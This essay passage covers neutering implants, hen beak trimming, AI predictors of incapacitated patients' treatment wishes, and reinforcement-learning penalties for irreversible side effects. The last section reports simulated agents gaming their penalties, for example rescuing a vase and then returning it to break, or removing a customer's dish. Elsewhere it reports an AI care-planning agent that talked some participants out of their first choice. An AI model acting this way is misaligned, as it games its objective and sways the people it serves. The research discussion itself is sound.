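The finding about Golden Retrievers' joints is probably real, since the effect is large, has a plausible cause and is consistent with other studies. For rarer diseases, the starting risk matters more. Romagnoli (2025) points out in *When – and whether – should we spay/neuter companion dogs* that this risk is often so low that even doubling it may not be a concern. For example, if neutering raises the risk of a tumour from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, 99 in 100 neutered dogs will still not develop it.

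### An implant that imitates castration

A dog owner who wants the effects of castration without making them permanent can ask a vet to implant a drug called deslorelin under the dog's skin. It works the same way as puberty blockers, stopping the testicles from making testosterone and sperm. The smaller implant lasts at least six months and the larger one at least twelve.

The implant also lets an owner preview the effects of castration. Many owners want a dog castrated because he fights or mounts, but *Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Cyproterone Acetate to Prevent Flare-Up Effect on Dogs* notes that vets often can't tell whether surgery will change the behaviour. In some dogs, aggression towards strangers and family members gets worse after surgery. WSAVA therefore recommends a "castration trial" with an implant first. If the dog still fights after a few months with almost no testosterone,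 castration probably wouldn't help, and the owner has learned this without doing anything irreversible.

*Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone (GnRH) Agonist Implants for Male Dog Fertility Suppression* describes a study of 24 dogs with the implant. By five weeks, owners reported less aggression towards other males in 79 per cent of the dogs, and within seven weeks, sexual behaviour had decreased in all but two. But none of the owners thought their dog had a problem before the implant, and owners can see improvements that aren't there, as the owners of the lame dogs on a placebo did.

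The preview has other limits. Testosterone rises before it falls, so the dog may behave worse at first. A six-month trial also can't show how castration would affect his risk of cancer at age nine. The implant and surgery also have different effects on luteinising hormone. After castration, the pituitary releases very large amounts of it for the rest of the dog's life, which researchers suspect contributes to some cancers, whereas deslorelin suppresses it. WSAVA leaves open whether years of implants carry the same risks as surgery. In a puppy, the drug would probably also keep the growth plates open longer, and stopping it later would not shorten bones that had already grown too long.

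The implant can permanently replace surgery only if someone remembers to renew it. *Chronic Use of Deslorelin in Dogs* reports that fertility usually returns within three to five months of the end of treatment, though a few dogs take a year or more. One owner kept a dog infertile for seven years, then forgot an appointment, and the dog fathered three pups with his sister. *Efficacy and Safety of 4.7 mg Deslorelin Acetate Implants*, a randomised trial in cats, found that the effect lasted about a year but varied between individuals, so an owner can't be sure when it will end. The implant is unsuitable for strays that nobody will catch again.

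### Norway's law and the vets' guidance

Norway presumes against neutering, the opposite of American practice. Its Animal Welfare Act, in the Norwegian government's translation, forbids surgery without a justifiable reason based on the animal's health, but permits castration where the animal's welfare requires it or for "other specific reasons", which leaves some room for neutering roaming cats. Torunn Knævelsrud of the Norwegian Food Safety Authority told Science Norway that neutering without a medical reason is "not the dog's need" and can't replace good training.

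Veterinary Practice, a trade magazine, describes a strict reading of the earlier Norwegian law, under which a vet could neuter a dog to treat a disease but not to prevent one. This does little harm to males, because their diseases are mostly treatable when they appear. But a vet would have to operate on a female when she is older and already seriously ill. On the Swedish estimate, spaying 100 bitches would prevent about 24 womb infections by the age of ten, but WSAVA's figures imply that between 5 and 20 of the dogs would become incontinent. An owner could reasonably choose to spay or to wait, so the strict reading seems too rigid for females.

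WSAVA neither promotes nor opposes neutering dogs. It accepts that any healthy bitch may stay intact if her owner and vet watch her health. If she is to be spayed, it prefers to wait until after her first or second heat. The Canadian Veterinary Medical Association's *WSAVA Calls for a ‘Paradigm Shift’ in Thinking on Reproduction Control* (2024) presents WSAVA's guidelines as a move away from "routine" neutering of owned animals. In an *Erratum* published in March 2025, Romagnoli, Krekeler and colleagues acknowledged that WSAVA's committees and member associations had not reached a consensus on the part of the guidelines that covers ethics. The association is preparing fuller guidance.

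Waiting is harder for shelters, because they have to trust a new owner to bring an intact puppy back, and some owners won't. Shelters that operate early for this reason are responding to owners' unreliability, which isn't the puppy's fault. An implant could prevent breeding until a large dog has finished growing, but the shelter would still have to trust the owner to return for the operation.

### Why hatcheries trim beaks

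A hen's wild relatives spend much of the day pecking and scratching for food. In a barn with little to search through, hens may peck each other instead. *The Effect of Hard Pecking Enrichment during Rear on Feather Cover* uses the term "injurious pecking" for behaviours including pulling out feathers, pecking at the vent or toes, and cannibalism. The victims suffer pain and distress, and some die. Birds that have lost many feathers may eat up to 40 per cent more. Housing, feed and breeding all affect the risk, which makes outbreaks hard to prevent.

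Trimming blunts the beak, which a hen can use to injure other birds. Farmers used to cut the beak with a hot blade, which hurts and can leave neuromas, tangled growths of nerve that may cause lasting pain. Many hatcheries now use infrared light instead. *Understanding How Infrared Beak Treatment Affects the Beak Tissue* explains that the light passes through the horny outer layer of the beak and damages the tissue underneath, so the tip stops regenerating and falls away over one to two weeks.

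*Beyond the Spectrum*, a review of infrared technology in poultry farming, cites a study that found no neuromas after this treatment and concluded that the hens were not in constant pain. But the absence of neuromas rules out only one cause of lasting pain, and the bird still loses part of a sense organ. The beak contains receptors for touch, temperature and pain, and a hen uses it to pick up food, preen and build a nest. According to *Welfare Consequences of Omitting Beak Trimming in Barn Layers*, trimmed hens are less able to manipulate things, which is noticeable when they try to remove parasites.

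A hen benefits when the other hens' beaks are trimmed. She would be best off if hers were the only one left whole, but a farmer can't arrange that for every hen. A court deciding about DE or DD had one ward to consider, while a farmer has thousands of hens that can injure each other. Trimming the whole flock can still be in a hen's interests if she gains more from the others' blunt beaks than she loses with the tip of her own.

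### Flocks with whole beaks

*Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels* (Weeks, Lambton and Williams, 2016) combined data on 3,851 flocks and found higher mortality in flocks with intact beaks than in trimmed ones. *Review of rearing-related factors affecting the welfare of laying hens* cites an older experiment in cages in which 40 to 51 per cent of untrimmed hens died, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of trimmed hens.

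More recent figures are lower. In *Effects of Management Strategies on Non-Beak-Trimmed Laying Hens in Furnished Cages*, 8.89 per cent of untrimmed hens died, compared with 2.55 per cent of trimmed ones. At that rate, a hatchery has to trim about sixteen chicks to prevent one death, though trimming also protects some of the surviving hens from being pecked. The researchers gave some birds perches and objects during rearing, then scratching mats and more objects in the laying cages. Among untrimmed hens, this reduced deaths and made the birds less afraid of an unfamiliar object.

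Breed also matters. *Can Non-Beak Treated Hens be Kept in Commercial Furnished Cages?* compared two commercial breeds and found more deaths from pecking in one, though the farm's routines may have better suited the breed with fewer deaths. Untrimmed hens died more often in this experiment too, but only because the staff culled whole cages of them.

Weeks and colleagues found that mortality in free-range flocks averaged 10 per cent and ranged from 0 to 69.3 per cent. With a range that wide, mortality must depend a good deal on factors other than beak trimming.

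Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland prohibit beak trimming, and Germany and the Netherlands have since ended the practice. Finnish farmers have kept untrimmed hens for decades. Kaukonen and Valros (2019) surveyed these farmers for *Feather Pecking and Cannibalism in Non-Beak-Trimmed Laying Hen Flocks*. The 35 replies showed strong support for leaving beaks untrimmed, which many farmers considered more ethical and perfectly workable. Farmers whose hens had pecked each other to death may have left the business before the survey. Still, a country can evidently produce eggs without trimming beaks, although pecking remains a problem. In Norway, about 85 per cent of hens live in aviaries (barns with several levels), and Kittelsen, Tahamtani and colleagues (2022), in *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers*, found more deaths in flocks that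 had lost more feathers.

Britain planned to ban beak trimming from 2011 and then from 2016, but dropped the plan both times for fear of outbreaks of pecking. European Union law still lets member states allow trimming in chicks under ten days old. In 2023 the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, recommended ending it. Belga News Agency's *EFSA calls for better chicken welfare as EU reviews animal welfare legislation* quotes EFSA as saying that trimming "should not be necessary if good management practices are applied". Researchers who work on infrared treatment reply that very few alternatives are as effective yet. Both could be right, because a method that works on a well-run farm may fail on an average one.

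### Changing the barn before the bird

Beyond its rules on surgery, Norway's act lets people keep animals only if the animals can adapt satisfactorily to the way they are kept, and it requires keepers to provide surroundings that suit the needs of the species and the individual. On this view, a keeper who controls an animal's surroundings should change them before altering the animal.

That order makes sense because a farmer can remove a perch that doesn't help, but trimming a beak is permanent. The farmer also chose the barn, so the hens suffer for someone else's decision, much as DE suffered from his carers' restrictions. Bald patches in a flock indicate a problem with the light, litter or feed. Trimming reduces the damage without fixing the cause, so it can hide bad housing from the farmer and inspectors.

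But changing an animal's surroundings isn't always kinder than altering its body. Dim light reduces pecking but leaves hens living in gloom, and a guardian who keeps a dog shut in to avoid castrating him makes a similar trade. The principle has to mean improving the surroundings, since otherwise a keeper could satisfy it by restricting the animal's freedom instead of removing part of its body.

Change can also be slow. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft law, due for presentation on 9 December, that would give existing farms twelve years to replace their cages. Those cages held about 135 million hens in 2025, a third of the EU's flock. Campaigners call the delay far too long. An EU court ruling in November, reported in Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026), has added to the pressure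 on the Commission. If a hen spends about eighteen months on a farm, eight generations could pass before the last cages go. The reform could even increase demand for trimming, since Weeks and colleagues found higher mortality in loose housing than in cages.

A farmer whose chicks hatch next month can't wait for any of this. Hatcheries do infrared treatment months before anyone knows whether the flock will peck, and trimming older birds hurts more. Better surroundings are still the right aim for the industry, but a hen that will live in a bad barn may be better off trimmed. EFSA's opinion, *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, offers a middle option, blunting the beak without trimming it. A rough surface in the feeder can do this as the hen eats, and because the beak keeps growing, its point would return if the farmer removed the surface.

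Cost is a weaker excuse. The Commission estimates in the leaked draft that the reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of an egg, including 0.1 cent to end the killing of male chicks. The remaining 0.2 cents comes to about 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. A farmer who pays this may lose customers to one who doesn't, which is why the draft reportedly includes comparable rules for imports.

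Sometimes hens keep pecking each other despite everything the keeper tries, and *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* concludes that no management method is guaranteed to prevent this. A regulator could then treat trimming as an English court treated DD's sterilisation, and allow it only where the farmer can show that gentler methods have failed. The permission should expire so that farmers try those methods again with the next flock. Farmers could also switch to a calmer breed, which would not harm any living hen.

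The principle applies only to people who control the surroundings. Someone who feeds stray cats behind a restaurant can't fence them in or bring them back for implants, so surgery is much easier to justify for them than for a dog in an Oslo flat. At the other extreme, a farmer decides whether to have hens at all, whereas Ashley's parents had a daughter to care for whatever happened. If a farmer can't keep a certain kind of hen decently without cutting her beak, he or she can stop buying that kind.

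## AI that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose

When Nancy Cruzan's parents first went to court, their evidence of what she would have wanted was little more than a remark she had made to a housemate. Many families have no more than that, because most people never write down their wishes. Since 2007, researchers have proposed using a computer program, called a preference predictor, to estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen. It is meant to support substituted judgment, so it suits adults who had views before they lost capacity.

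### How often relatives are right

A surrogate, usually a relative, makes decisions for an incapacitated patient. To test surrogates, researchers ask someone what she would want if, say, a stroke had left her in a coma on a ventilator and her heart then stopped. Separately, they ask her husband to predict her answer. David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time.

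*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) calls surrogates' success rate "only slightly greater than chance" and cites three sources. One is the 2006 review, which found 68 per cent accuracy. The other two, by Ciroldi and colleagues and by Stocking and colleagues, asked whether patients would agree to take part in research rather than whether they would want treatment. *Legislation on research involving patients* (Kuiper, Veelo and colleagues, 2007) summarises Ciroldi's result as surrogates being wrong about patients' choices in a third to a half of cases. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard and colleagues) gives a range of 54 to 68 per cent, also citing the French group behind Ciroldi's study. So two-thirds is the better estimate for treatment decisions, and much of the pessimism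 about surrogates comes from questions about research.

Average accuracy can still overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. In a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment for a hypothetical stroke. They were right 96 per cent of the time, but 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" every time would have been slightly more accurate. When surrogates predicted whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial, which divided the patients more evenly, they were right only about half the time.

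Patients also change their minds. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. A wife who remembered perfectly what her husband said years ago could still be wrong about what he wanted last month. The same problem limits any computer that learns from his old statements.

### Predicting from people like the patient

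The first predictor used no information about the individual patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) based a simple rule on surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. In scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

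Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of them also gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the description sounded bad. Still, a rule that treats everyone alike did as well as people's own families.

A more detailed predictor would use traits such as age, sex, religion and diagnosis. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building one from a large survey. The first test of a version that used machine learning was *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third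 added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

That is a real result, but it covers one decision and compares the predictions with survey answers, not with choices made in a hospital. It is also less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. If 65 per cent of them wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time.

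### How sure a doctor should be

Even if an AI predicts patients' choices more accurately than their relatives do, that isn't enough to justify stopping treatment, because wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are not equally bad. Suppose that wrongly stopping is nine times as bad, and that a hospital has 100 patients who each have a 70 per cent chance of having wanted to refuse life support. If doctors stop treatment for all of them, they wrong 30 people on average, which is 30 × 9 = 270 units of harm. If they continue, they wrong 70 people on average, which is 70 units. They should therefore continue, even though most of these patients would have refused.

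By the same formula as in Cruzan's case, doctors should stop treatment only if the probability of refusal is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. That is well below 0.9, so by this formula the survey alone would not justify stopping treatment.

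A relative's opinion can raise the probability. Suppose a population-based predictor gives a 75 per cent chance that a man would refuse, and his daughter agrees. If she is right 68 per cent of the time whichever way he leans, and her mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's, the odds of refusal rise from 3:1 to about 6.4:1, or a probability of about 86 per cent. That is still too low, but the probability could easily pass 90 per cent if he had also told his doctor last year that he would refuse.

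The relevant probability is the one for the individual patient. A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time overall may give a few patients a 95 per cent probability of refusing treatment, and those predictions might be good enough to act on. But researchers would first have to check that about 95 in every 100 such patients would refuse, which an overall accuracy figure can't show.

Nobody can derive the number nine from data. Justice Brennan, who thought both mistakes in Cruzan's case were irrevocable, would presumably have chosen a much lower number. If the two mistakes were equally bad, 70 per cent would be enough. A patient could settle this in advance by saying which mistake she fears more, and this may be more useful to her doctors than knowing whether she would want a ventilator.

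### A language model of one patient

Some critics object to population-based prediction even if it is accurate. They argue that respecting a woman's autonomy means basing decisions on her own reasons, and that her age and religion are not reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor in 2024 to meet this objection. Engineers would take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on material that could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Her doctors could then ask the model what she would want. Based on her own writing, it might predict that she would accept a feeding tube even if most women her age would refuse one.

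Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the many critics of that proposal. They mainly argue that the tool should be judged against relatives, who are often wrong, rather than against certainty. It could also help patients who have no relatives, and relieve other families of some of the feeling that they alone are responsible. To protect privacy, a hospital could run the model on its own computers, ideally with permission the patient gave while she had capacity.

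Critics such as Nikola Biller-Andorno reply that a tool used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should be clearly more accurate than the relatives are. Earp and colleagues accept that the case for the tool is strongest if it is. As evidence that this is possible, they cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model simulate them. Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would far exceed most surrogates. But the 85 per cent is the rate at which the simulations matched participants' actual answers, about 69 per cent, divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, about 81 per cent. The questions were mostly about social attitudes and often had more than two possible answers, so the 69 per cent isn't directly comparable with surrogates' 68 per cent,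 and it doesn't show that the simulations would be more accurate than surrogates.

Tests closer to medicine give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a sample of answers about treatments and had it predict other answers. It was correct about 70 per cent of the time. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. The team's later *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes such results as predictions of average choices, and says it was still unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

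*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) directly tested how well language models predict an individual's choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also decline to choose. The examples therefore contained information about the individual that the language models failed to use. Newer models may do better, and so may fine-tuned models, which this test did not include. But if a patient has answered a set of structured questions, a much simpler program may predict her choices better than a language model imitating her.

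Earp and colleagues want the tool to depart in some cases from the choice the patient would really have made. If she would have refused an injection only because she was terrified of needles, they would have it recommend what fits her deeper values instead. That seems kinder, but it makes the tool harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what a person says she would choose, but to check this kind of recommendation, somebody has to decide which of her values are the deeper ones.

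### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalised predictor (P4) fails no matter what the patient has left behind. If her emails and records show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them without a model. They would also learn more that way, because fine-tuning discards the context of a remark, such as whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago it was. If her writings contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns it learned from other people. It then has the same defect as the population-based predictor, but the defect is harder to notice because the answer sounds like her.

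Marchegiani instead proposes a tool that would search the patient's files for passages relevant to the decision and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. An example from Earp and colleagues unintentionally supports this idea. They imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing an email from the patient, John, to a man named Jack, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John had written that he would not want to be kept alive like that. The email itself would persuade John's family, and a search tool could find it without predicting anything.

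The argument that the tool misleads is stronger than the argument that it is unnecessary, which assumes that a person can recognise any useful evidence by reading it. In the kidney study, researchers could not predict someone's next choice from any single earlier choice, but they could from 20 together. A lifetime of small decisions about risk, pain and independence might be informative in the same way. A search tool can also mislead through the passages it selects. Anyone who has written emails for thirty years has probably said something bleak about hospitals, and five such passages on one page would look like a settled view.

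The risk that families will give the prediction too much authority is harder to address. A grieving son who reads a refusal in his mother's phrasing may take it as her own statement. There is no good reason for the tool to imitate her voice. Developers could also reduce the risk by giving the answer as a plain probability and showing how much it changes without her personal data. If it hardly changes, the family would know that the prediction is based mostly on data about other people.

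Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, would rather use AI to help people write their own instructions while they can. They argue that an advance directive is both evidence of what a person wants and a decision she has made, and that no prediction, however accurate, can make that decision for her. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. They like the suggestion that a predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct, which would turn the prediction into a choice.

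Even this help can influence the answer. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes a test of an AI agent for planning future care. In about 12 per cent of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant came to accept its reasoning. Some of these participants may have thought more clearly as a result, while others may have just given in.

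### Children

A child has no past adult preferences to reconstruct, so Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider predicting what she will want later. They accept that such a prediction can't support substituted judgment as it does for adults, but think it could inform a judgment of her best interests. They expect it to be most useful for children who have some ability to decide but lack full capacity.

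Wilkinson and colleagues base their main example on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. Treatment for leukaemia had damaged her heart. She later accepted the transplant, and at eighteen she said, "I'm glad I changed my mind at the time I did". Wilkinson and colleagues think that if her doctors could have predicted this reliably, they would have had some reason to oppose her refusal. That reason would not have been decisive, since some ethicists hold that young people have a right to make their own mistakes.

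But forecasting later approval creates a bias towards almost any treatment that keeps the patient alive. If Hannah had died, there would have been no eighteen-year-old to regret the refusal. Wilkinson and colleagues also worry about self-reinforcing preferences, where acting on a prediction helps to make it true, as it might with a cochlear implant. A model predicting a deaf newborn's preferences would also have little data beyond her family's traits and what other deaf people came to want. It would be better to predict something narrower that doctors could check by waiting, such as whether a frightened fourteen-year-old is likely to accept a treatment within a week.

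### Who would decide

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody had developed a working prototype for clinical practice. The Swiss models have since passed a test on survey data, but Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, has been planning to test models on past patients' data. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he hopes to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient recovers enough to say whether it was right, and patients who recover may have wanted different things from those who died.

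Patients seem to like the idea of using a predictor. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 patients in which 79 per cent would want a predictor to contribute to the decision if an accident left them unable to decide. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported predictors but wanted surrogates to decide how to use them. Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use a prediction to refuse expensive care.

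Earp and colleagues leave the final decision to relatives and doctors, as does Marchegiani. Rid and Wendler also considered stronger roles for a predictor, including a default that doctors would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. People would formally remain in charge, but a tired family would find it hard to disagree. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to let an algorithm decide when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. These patients have the most to gain from a predictor, since otherwise strangers have to guess. But nobody who knew them would be there to notice a mistake, so a hospital that used a predictor should at least appoint someone to argue against the prediction before stopping treatment.

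## Penalising lost options in reinforcement learning

A preference predictor only informs the people who decide, but an AI system that acts by itself needs some way to tell irreversible actions from reversible ones. Computer scientists have mostly studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

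Anything the designers leave out of the reward has no effect on what the agent learns. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a version of this. If neither an agent's reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, changing which outcomes count as harm to that person makes no difference to its training. Suppose an agent looks after the nineteen-year-old woman from the first example and earns a reward for every month in which she doesn't become pregnant. If sterilisation fails slightly less often than an implant, the agent will learn to choose sterilisation. The designers could penalise sterilisation, but they would also have to think of every other permanent mistake. A side-effect penalty is meant to make such a list unnecessary by reducing the reward whenever the agent changes the world in ways its task did not require.

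Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that programs which maximise expected value are biased towards irreversible action because they underrate option value. This is true of a program that treats each decision as a single calculation, but an agent that plans ahead and accounts for what it may learn later would choose to wait in the earlier worked example. The better reason to penalise lost options is that the reward may be wrong. Designers usually correct a reward after seeing what it leads to, which is too late if the agent has already done something permanent.

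### Learning to go back

One early approach was to train agents to undo their own work. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return everything to its starting state. Before each action, the second policy estimated how well it could get back afterwards. If the estimate was below a threshold, the agent dropped the action and returned to the start. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the time needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the agent eventually did as well as an ordinary agent while needing half as many resets.

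An agent trained like this still learns which actions it can't undo partly by taking some of them. That is acceptable in a simulation, where someone can reset the agent, but nobody can reset a ward. The method also measures only whether the agent can return to its starting state, so it treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that takes account of how much the agent has ruled out. If the best policy takes *n* steps to get from state *x* to state *y*, the reachability R(*x*, *y*) is γⁿ (or its average, if chance is involved). It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the present state *s* with a baseline state *b*:

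d(*s*, *b*) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states *x*, of max(R(*b*, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability across all states. The "max" means that a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero, so it can't cancel out a loss elsewhere. The agent then learns from its ordinary reward minus β × d, where the designers choose the weight β.

The woman's case can be modelled with three states: untreated, on a contraceptive, and sterilised. She can move between the first two in one step, and from either of them to sterilisation in one step, but she can't leave the sterilised state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

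| From | To untreated | To contraceptive | To sterilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On a contraceptive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sterilised | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the untreated state. The contraceptive makes only the untreated state harder to reach, lowering its reachability from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1 ÷ 3, or 0.033. Sterilisation makes both the untreated state and the contraceptive state unreachable, with losses of 1 and 0.9, so its penalty is 1.9 ÷ 3, or 0.633, nineteen times the contraceptive's. If β is 10, the agent will sterilise her only if doing so earns at least 6 more in reward than the contraceptive.

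Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, so a penalty for losing that position was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter one. With a penalty based on relative reachability, it took the longer one. The program could compute reachability between all pairs of states only because the grid was tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything much more complex.

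### Every state counts the same

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, whether or not the ward would ever want to be in it, so the penalty depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. If they list ten brands of contraceptive as separate states, sterilisation rules out all ten, and its penalty rises from 0.633 to (1 + 10 × 0.9) ÷ 12, or 0.833, even though nothing about the woman has changed.

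The penalty would also be the same for Eve as for DD, although only DD was known to be in danger from a pregnancy. Millum raised the same objection to Feinberg's right to an open future. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, learned from human feedback. Suppose the untreated state has a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The penalty for sterilisation is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89. If the untreated and sterilised states swap weights, the penalty is 0.19. The people who supply the weights therefore largely decide the case, and they face the same question that judges and guardians face now.

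The formula also measures what the agent can bring about, which may differ from what the ward can. An agent that locks a man with dementia in his bedroom can unlock the door one step later, so it pays almost nothing, though he has lost the use of the house. Relative reachability works against permanence and does little against restriction. (Measuring the ward's own control over what happens is the aim of work on empowerment.)

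The three-state example also leaves out elapsed time. Eleven implants in a row, at 0.033 each, carry a total penalty of about 0.37, compared with 0.633 for the operation, though either leaves the woman childless. With no discount, reversible steps carry no penalty, so the total for the eleven implants would be zero.

### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline, the state in which the agent started, works if only the agent changes the world, but a child also changes on her own. Suppose an agent begins looking after a girl of nine. At twelve she can't go back to being nine, so the agent is penalised for her growing up and could get more reward by preventing it. The hormones Ashley was given, or a course of puberty blockers, would count as keeping options open.

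Krakovna and colleagues produced this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it, and the agent's only task is to walk to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the change is irreversible.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline caused a new problem in a test where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so the agent keeps being penalised for as long as the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put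 the vase back on the belt to break. An agent that earned a one-off reward for saving a patient's life would have a similar reason to let her die afterwards.

At each step, the third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for each change only once and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, the program simulates both futures for some time with the agent doing nothing further. Delayed effects matter in cases like early neutering, where a dog may develop joint problems years after the operation. The simulation requires a good model of the future, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

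Under both do-nothing baselines, an agent incurs no penalty for options lost through delay. If an agent responsible for a deaf baby waits, the result is by definition the same as the baseline, so the penalty is zero. If it arranges a cochlear implant, it is penalised for any natural hearing that the surgery destroys. The penalty therefore always favours waiting, even while the child is irreversibly losing the chance of fluent speech. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with a driving agent. On a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road.

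For a ward, the equivalent default might be what a competent carer would do. A competent carer would raise the question of an implant in the first months, so an agent that let the years pass would be penalised for the lost speech. But a programmer would first have to define competent care, and doctors and Deaf advocates have disagreed about what it is. Comparing the ward with her own earlier state doesn't solve this, because the agent would then be penalised for her losing her milk teeth as well as her chance of speech. Whichever baseline is chosen, separating the losses a guardian should prevent from those that are part of growing up requires somebody's judgment about what is good for the child.

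Balogh's model of a carer handles delay differently. A simulated agent looks after people who become thirsty and must have water within two steps. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the agent can spend a step replacing it. If the water is poisoned, two steps remain and the agent does its own task first, nobody suffers at that moment, so the action gets the full score of 1 for its immediate effect. But there is no longer time both to replace the water and to serve it. When the score is based on the best result the agent can still guarantee, it drops to 0.2, and only replacing the water at once is acceptable. This penalises waiting. It works because the designer specified in advance that thirst and poisoning are harms and how bad each one is, which is much easier to do for thirst than for childlessness.

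### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers give the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. For each one, the agent learns Q(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could collect in future if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

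penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum, over the extra goals, of |Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, nothing)|

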